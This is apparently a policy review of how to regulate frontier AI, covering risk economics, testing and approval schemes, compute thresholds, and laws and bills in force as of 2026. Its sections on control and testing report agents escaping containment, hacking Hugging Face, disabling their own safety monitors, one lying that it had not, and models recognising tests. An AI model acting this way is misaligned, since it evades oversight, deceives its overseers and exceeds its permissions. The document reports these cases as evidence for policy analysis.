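They prove that this policy has the best guaranteed result, however the company learns. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a firm limit on experiments. However, the newer model has a single company and a regulator that can measure and cap its progress. A developer with rivals might continue up to the cap even after learning something worrying.

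Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, studied a choice between two competing lines of research and favoured instruments that act after harm, particularly liability. He also found that the best approach depends on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits. Liability is limited for the largest harms because the damages could exceed what a developer can pay.

### Growth against extinction

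Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumed that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year of use and also carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and each person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is roughly 6. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises, and at some point they should stop.

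How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. Under a risk aversion of 2, another common assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, so they should not start at all.

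Jones calls his risk figures completely made up. He wanted to show which quantities matter, not to recommend a policy. Nobody in his model can wait for a test or learn from experience, so the model covers the size of the loss but not its irreversibility. It also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A safety rule that suits a rich country could therefore seem too strict in a poor one.

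### What delay loses for good

If AI can speed up the search for a cancer drug, some patients will die because regulators took a year to test the AI. Their deaths are as permanent as any caused by a disaster, and the delay also holds back later research that would have built on that year's work. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, accepts the general point that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, had criticized strong precaution on related grounds. Refusing a technology also has risks, so a rule against taking risks can forbid both using the technology and refusing it.

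The worked example partly supports the objection. If the lives saved raise the benefits from 10 to 12 a period, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 11.8. Similarly, in Jones's models people become much more willing to accept existential risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because the benefit and the risk are then both measured in years of life.

Defenders of delay reply with Sunstein's distinction between two meanings of irreversibility. A loss can be permanent because nothing replaces what has gone, as when a patient dies, or because it removes later choices. Delaying a model for a year does the first kind of harm but leaves society free to release it next year, whereas extinction removes every later choice, including the chance to correct a mistake. That is a sound reason to treat the two losses differently, but a regulator must still count the patients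 who die because of the delay.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Suppose somebody claims that a new video game has a one in a billion chance of ending civilisation, and that civilisation is worth a trillion in the units of the example. The expected loss is 1,000, fifty times the benefit of an ordinary release, so by this reasoning the regulator should ban the game. Anyone can make the same argument for banning any product by imagining a large enough loss.

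The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. The game might inspire the engineer who one day deflects an asteroid, and there is no more evidence for one story than for the other. Weitzman's condition also helps answer the objection, since it reserves special treatment for cases where neither experience nor theory limits the damage.

The case for precaution with AI also does not depend on such tiny odds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this valuation justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk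 from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. The result supports spending on safety only if that spending works, and it does not show that delay is worthwhile. It also will not persuade someone who puts the risk at one in a million, since avoiding that risk is worth $10 per person.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past house fires, and an engineer can calculate the load that will break a bridge, but nobody can do either for extinction by AI. They therefore consider the published figures guesses that look more exact than they are, and argue that a government needs a better reason to restrict people's freedom.

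Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that an invention takes decades to pay off, because it has to become a useful product and organisations have to change how they work before they get much from it. They expect people to remain in control during that time. They would make society more resilient instead of restricting models, using measures that help whether the danger is large or small: stronger cyber defences, better biosecurity, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also fear that restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile.

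The speed of AI adoption remains in dispute. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one side expects the need for regulatory approval, fear of lawsuits and slow-moving organisations to delay adoption however capable the systems become. The other side thinks advanced AI could solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job. People have taken up AI at record speed, but the review finds no effect yet on the economy as a whole. That is consistent with slow adoption, but also with a lag like that of electricity, which took decades to show up in productivity figures.

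For catastrophic risk, the speed of adoption may matter less than either side suggests. The RubyGems attack that researchers traced to OpenAI's agents did not depend on most businesses having reorganised around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the registry survived, as a resilient system should. That is a fair point about disasters that leave survivors to repair the damage, but resilience cannot help after extinction. Resilience to lesser disasters takes years to build, which is another reason to slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit still works when waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm.

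A government that refuses to estimate the odds of catastrophe is still making a decision, because allowing a release means acting as if the danger were small enough to accept. The real disagreement is over the burden of proof, which Weitzman puts on those who ignore the worst outcomes and Narayanan and Kapoor put on those who want to restrict people.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock look for a policy that both camps could accept. They think the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate and may drive development to countries with less oversight. But a government that starts hiring experts only once the danger is obvious will be too late. They would build the capacity to regulate now, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection and government testing, and leave heavier rules until the need is clear. This applies option value to the regulator itself,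 because building capacity now keeps heavier rules available later. They say the burden on companies would be negligible, but this is harder to believe of the mandatory tests they include than of whistleblower protection.

### What experts think the odds are

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from late 2023, before the systems and incidents of the past two years. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but most of the people invited did not reply. Individual experts' estimates differ far more. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within 30 years, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has put the risk below 0.01%.

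Skilled forecasters are less worried than specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The institute later had a worried group and a sceptical group discuss the risk for weeks, and they ended about as far apart as they had started. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 20%, and the sceptics put it at roughly 0.1%. Little of the gap came from disagreement about what would happen before 2030, so the next few years may not settle it.

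These estimates cover all AI over many decades, and a single release would carry only a fraction of the risk. In the worked example, waiting a full period for a perfect test is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1.7%, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular model exceeds that threshold. If the test takes a tenth of a period, the threshold drops to about 0.17%. Faster tests would therefore let legislators who disagree about the odds agree on a short delay.

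## Choosing the form and moment of advance control

A short test before release is one of several ways to act before harm occurs. A legislator could require much less, such as a form with the company's name, or much more, such as permission to start training. These controls differ in who decides and who has to prove what, and each tends to fail differently.

### From registration to a shutdown order

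| Control | What the developer files | Who decides | Burden of proof | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Its identity and the existence of a large model or training run | Nobody, since the regulator only keeps a list | The regulator must show that a company should have registered | A developer stays hidden or just below the threshold |
| Published safety plan | The risks it will look for and its response to them | The developer | The regulator must show that the developer broke its own plan | The plan is too vague to break |
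| Incident reporting | What happened and why | The developer, at first, because it judges whether an event counts | The regulator must show that the developer hid or ignored an event | The developer does not notice the incident |
| Independent audit | Records, and access to staff and models | The auditor gives an opinion and the developer acts on it or not | The developer must satisfy the auditor | The developer pays the auditor or limits what it examines |
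| Government testing | Access to the model and details of its safeguards | Officials report, and the developer decides on release | The government must find the danger | Officials have too little time or skill |
| Approval before release | A full file of test results and safeguards | The regulator | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | Nobody has defined "safe enough" |
| Licence to train | A plan for the training run, its security and the expected abilities | The regulator | The developer must justify a model that does not exist yet | The forecast is wrong |
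| Emergency stop | Little in advance, perhaps proof that a shutdown works | A minister or a judge | The government must show that danger is close | The order comes too late or the system does not stop |

Registration does little on its own, but officials cannot inspect a laboratory they have never heard of. A developer would also find it hard to hide a very large model. Training one takes a large data centre, so the company that owns the chips may notice a run that the developer did not report, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?*

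A published safety plan barely constrains a developer that promises little in it. The law can demand more, either through broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, or through specific rules about which tests to run. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles under close supervision and making them more specific over time. This approach assumes that regulators do not yet know enough to write good rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. A regulator with so little expertise may struggle to do either, and the paper calls for governments to build up their capacity urgently.

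Incident reporting depends on the developer noticing the incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the breach to 11–13 July and says OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. A reporting period that began at discovery would have started six days after the attack ended. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, so a duty to report near misses might have produced very few reports.

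An auditor can find what the developer missed if it is allowed to look in the right place. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A law could let the auditor choose what to examine, and could also name subjects that every audit must cover. A reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

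Government testers may know classified facts about weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors do not. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An order President Trump signed in June 2026 added a classified benchmark and has the National Security Agency determine which models are advanced enough for the scheme, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The tests remain voluntary, though Senator Hawley called for a law to make them mandatory, according to King & Spalding. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that they already amount to disguised licensing because officials can punish a company in other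 ways.

A licence to train would apply much earlier. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes requiring one for any training run above 10^25 operations. Applicants would submit plans for managing risks and shutting the system down. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and create federal permits for advanced AI development. A new department could keep adjusting the threshold, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Under either proposal, the regulator would have to judge a model before it existed. The developer could show how securely it would train the model, but could only predict what it would be able to do.

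To order an emergency stop, the government has to prove danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department persuade a federal judge first, though outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a political decision, but a hearing takes time. The order is also useless if the system does not stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed during an escape in September.

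### Drug approval and its two errors

Many proposals for approving frontier AI before release borrow from drug regulation. In the United States, a company first tests a new drug on animals. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows human trials, the company usually gives the drug to a small group of healthy volunteers in Phase I to check for toxic effects. In Phases II and III, it gives the drug to growing numbers of patients to test whether it is safe and effective. The company then submits the results in a very long application, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug. Even after approval, the FDA can ask for more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

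Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The veto makes companies take the tests seriously. A company that cannot sell a drug without good trials will run more trials than it otherwise would, and run them the way the regulator wants. It also has a reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next drug.

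Congress built the FDA's drug approval system in response to disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, describes one involving Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that went on sale in 1937. The manufacturer had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze, which killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug, required proof that the drug worked and barred sales until the FDA approved it.

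The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, would bring back approval by silence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate it, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an agency with too few testers to keep up would approve models it hadn't finished evaluating.

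Any gatekeeper can approve something harmful or block something good. Suppose 100 models apply for approval and two of them are dangerous. A lenient test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, while a strict test catches 99% and wrongly fails 30%. The average results are:

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models approved | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Safe models blocked | 9.8 | 29.4 |

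The strict test blocks about 109 more safe models for each extra dangerous one it stops. That may be justified if a dangerous model could kill millions of people, but it clearly would not be if the worst result were bad tax advice.

Officials face more pressure over approving a harmful product than over blocking a beneficial one. People harmed by a bad drug are identifiable and can sue, while patients who die for lack of a blocked drug may never have heard of it. People with AIDS partly changed this in the late 1980s by protesting at the FDA, which then sped up approval of drugs for serious diseases. With frontier AI, the pressure might favor approval from the start, because a blocked model would belong to a famous company with customers waiting for it.

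AI models are also harder to test than drugs. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas developers and customers keep changing AI models, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one. Doctors know from long experience to check for damage to the liver or heart, but some of the dangers of AI may be ones that nobody has imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Keeping a failed drug off the market also usually prevents it from doing harm, whereas a thief could steal and use an AI model that its developer never released.

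They thought that approval might become workable for AI later, with better tests and an industry more used to oversight. Drug regulators have trouble with enforcement too. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

*Certified Safe* based its scheme mainly on the approval of aircraft designs. Before training, the developer would give the regulator a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities would progress and proof of its security. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements for release and on experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card setting out how the company could use the model. *Certified Safe* pointed out that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. But the US aviation regulator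 also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice abroad and killed 346 people. Boeing had told the regulator too little about the flight-control software responsible.

As of December 2026, no federal law required approval before release. When Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences in 2023, they thought the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks. OpenAI now puts one of its own models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the danger is less hypothetical, but federal policy has moved away from licensing. Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting order in January 2025 and stated in his own order of June 2026 that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Critics can now oppose approval without denying the danger. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepted that the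 concerns about cyberattacks were legitimate but called government approval the wrong response.

### Training, internal use or release

A check at release would have come too late to stop the July attack. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible.

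Other incidents followed the same pattern. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents left a test environment and reached outside organisations. OpenAI improved its security after July, but its agents escaped again in September and it paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

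Agents have also caused trouble during ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October two of OpenAI's agents interfered with safety monitoring while doing coding jobs inside the company. One turned off security alerts, and the other removed its own monitor and told a programmer that it had not. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. In November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, though it never ran them.

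None of these incidents came close to meeting the legal definition of a catastrophe. As of early November, Baker Botts knew of no disclosed incident that had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The companies discovered and disclosed many of the incidents themselves, so a company that searches harder for incidents may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

A rule that requires a safety test before internal use must also cover how the developer runs its tests, because the July attack happened during one. Biologists handle an unknown virus in a secure laboratory from the start, before they know how dangerous it is. A similar rule for AI would require isolation, monitoring and a working shutdown system before the first risky experiment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that safeguards the company already uses on its public products would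 have detected the incident as unsafe. Requiring the same monitoring inside the company would add little burden, though the October incidents suggest that the monitoring must be hard for agents to turn off.

Control over training comes earlier still, when the regulator knows the least. *Certified Safe* suggests that a developer measure a model's abilities at intervals during training and pause if they rise faster than it predicted. Requiring an official to approve every step would greatly slow ordinary research, because a laboratory trains many experimental models that it never releases. A regulator could instead approve a company's security and plans in advance and then carry out inspections.

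A check at release is still useful because the regulator can then examine the finished product, including its filters and terms of access, and judge how easily a customer could misuse it. The regulator may not know much about the potential for misuse while the model is in training. But release is too late to prevent an escape or theft during development, so a legislator who worries about both dangers needs some control during development and some at release.

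### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can turn off a hosted model that proves dangerous, but it cannot recall an open-weight one. In 1937 FDA inspectors and chemists tracked down the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous elixir, but nobody could do that with a popular open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can make more. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

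A developer can reverse the deployment of a hosted model only while it controls the model. If a thief copies the parameters, the developer cannot recall the copy. Losing control of the computers that run the model could have a similar effect. Hindustan Times reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November 2026 that OpenAI's escaped agents had taken over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure.

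Open-weight models usually trail the best hosted ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the average lag at about three months. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated about a year. Both estimates are old for such a fast-moving industry. They also measure general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

The lag between hosted and open-weight models limits what control over hosted models can achieve. Suppose a regulator holds back a hosted model that can find serious flaws in software, and three months later a foreign company publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The delay gives defenders three useful months to repair their systems, but the ability is then available to everyone, and the regulator may have no power over the foreign company.

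This is a good reason to apply the strictest check before a developer publishes a model's parameters. Testers should try the model without its safeguards, since some users will remove them. The law could also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for several months first, which would at least reveal common kinds of misuse. Supporters of open-weight models can reply that the benefits are permanent too. Researchers can study such a model in detail, and a small business can keep using it even if the developer closes down.

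### Computing thresholds and supervision of the whole company

The 10^26 threshold is popular because a developer can work out before training whether it will cross it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The training run would take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. If the price of computing later halves, the same run costs $70 million, and the threshold starts to cover smaller companies and models that are no longer near the frontier.

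The threshold can also miss powerful models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. o1 performed better when it had more computing time to answer a question, but the threshold doesn't count that time. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

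Regulators would also have to decide what counts toward the limit when, for example, a training run fails halfway and restarts, or a developer uses one model to produce training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but states could answer them differently, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below the limit. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would discourage developers from looking for those abilities.

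One proposal would regulate large developers as whole companies. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Supervisors could then look beyond individual models, for example at how a company vets its staff or protects a secret training method. Regulators supervise banks this way because banks' products change constantly and a failure in one part can spread to the rest. This approach would also suit cases like the July attack, which involved several models and weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems.

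The sample law would not cover a company that spends $900 million or a small team that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Company supervision also takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners at American government agencies. Supervising a few AI developers would take far fewer, but the regulator would have to compete with those developers for experts.

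A law can combine a test based on the model with one based on the company's finances. Anthropic's policy framework, as Baker Botts summarises it, would cover a company that trains very large models if it also has yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Requiring both tests spares small firms but can miss a dangerous model from one of them. A broader law could cover any company that met either test.

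ControlAI would apply licensing much more widely, by also requiring a licence for any data centre or cloud provider operating above 10^17 operations a second, a speed that about 100 of the leading AI chips of 2023 can reach. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would take more than three years. Such a low limit would make it harder to evade the law by splitting a run among small data centres, but it would also cover many universities and businesses that are far from the frontier.

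### Whether safety tests can carry the decision

In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell mentioned a concern that training might teach models to behave well during tests but not afterwards. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues checked whether models could recognise a test at all. They showed models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

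The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. In 2025, Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test. Good test results may therefore make a model look safer than it is, although a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

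Tests can still reveal danger. OpenAI's agents broke out in July while they were trying to solve a test. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Cross cites, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is good evidence of a problem, but 122 clean runs would have been weak evidence of safety. A statistical rule of thumb says that after n clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Here that is:

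3 ÷ 122 ≈ 2.5%

To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 runs that closely resembled real use, with no failures. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 failures a day.

Some tests have also become too easy. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured in the time a skilled person needs, before a model fails it half the time. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, but the plausible range ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks METR had. A regulator could not use that result to show that the model was below a limit of, say, 40 hours. Harder tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Having three skilled people try each of 100 month-long tasks would take 25 years of working time in total.

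Even a perfect safety test needs a threshold for passing. For airliners, aviation regulators say a catastrophic failure of a system should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier models have no such threshold. SB 53 defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but sets no acceptable probability. The Cato Institute, which opposes a vetting system like the FDA's, complains that under the current federal reviews nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release.

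A regulator could set the pass mark by comparing what people can do with a new model to what they can already do with search engines and existing models. Testers could measure this, but every new open-weight model would raise the baseline, so a long series of small increases in danger might all pass. A fixed standard would avoid that problem, such as a requirement that amateurs using the model cannot complete certain steps towards making a pathogen, but checking it would take slow and expensive trials with real people. Without an agreed pass mark, a bad result can justify blocking a release, but developers should still have to monitor models that do well and report incidents.

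## What laws and bills now require of frontier developers

The European Union, China and California have laws in force that apply to frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has only voluntary arrangements and bills. Among the laws in force, only China's makes a developer wait for officials before release.

Three of the federal bills would have the government step in at different points. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make companies keep a working off switch, which the homeland security secretary could order them to use after an incident. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development and then require approval before deployment,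 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties and timing | Highest penalty | Power to stop a model | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | A general-purpose model on the EU market, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; test and secure the model; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require restriction or recall | No |
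| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan, and a report by release; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None | No |
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing before launch | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | The regulator can refuse a filing or suspend a service | Yes, in practice |
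| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None | No |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | An advanced model that the government wants to test | Up to 30 days of access before release | None | None | No |
| September 2026 accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None | None | No |
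| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Safety plan, audits and outside assessment; report incidents within 72 hours | $10 million a day and ten years in prison for defying an order | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Keep a working shutdown; report incidents within 15 days | $20 million a day for defying an order | Homeland security secretary, after an incident | No |
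| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10^25 operations | Stop development until rules exist; then submit plans and seek approval | 20 years in prison | A new federal department | Yes |

### The laws in force

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that a model will reach it, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

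These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to fix, restrict or recall them. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

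A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a model can reach the public before any official has read the report. The EU has registration, government testing and the power to stop a model, but it does not require approval before release.

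California relies more on publicity. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can sue one that doesn't. No state official can order a company to withdraw a model. The reporting duty has a gap, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground, though it might qualify under the separate ground for models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk.

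New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's law by barring large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's, but it requires faster incident reports, and large developers must register with the state and disclose their owners. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists a third statute, Illinois's SB 315, as closely related to the other two.

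China requires the most before release, though mainly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to assess the service's security and file it with the internet regulator. Companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like approval, although officially it is only a filing. By November 2025, the regulator had listed more than 600 services, and several hundred applications built on models already filed had gone through a simpler registration.

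China's national standard for assessing AI models lists 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination or the infringement of people's rights. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. American and European law has no pass mark this clear. But while a 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers, it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen. The rules also don't cover models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer there could use a dangerous model internally for months without filing anything under these rules.

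### Voluntary access in Washington

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to an advanced model before release. It rules out mandatory licensing, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes. Two days later, two members of the House released the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

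A thirty-day delay is short and would reduce the benefits by about 0.4 in the earlier worked example, where each period lasted two years. A test of that length would be worth the wait even if it caught only 4% of dangerous models, provided somebody then held those models back. Under the order, only the developer can hold a model back, and it may also decline the test or release the model before the testers have finished.

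On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor over an unwelcome finding would be embarrassed but not fined.

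### The FRONTIER Act, tier by tier

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It covers any company that has trained a frontier model or started to, and adds duties as the company grows:

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over the past 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report by release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
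| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Pay for continuous outside assessment, with a report at least every six months |

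Under the registration clause, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing a complete one. The requirement therefore resembles Europe's general authorisation for telecommunications companies more than a licence.

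The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which could be weak. The outside assessor, a licensed independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

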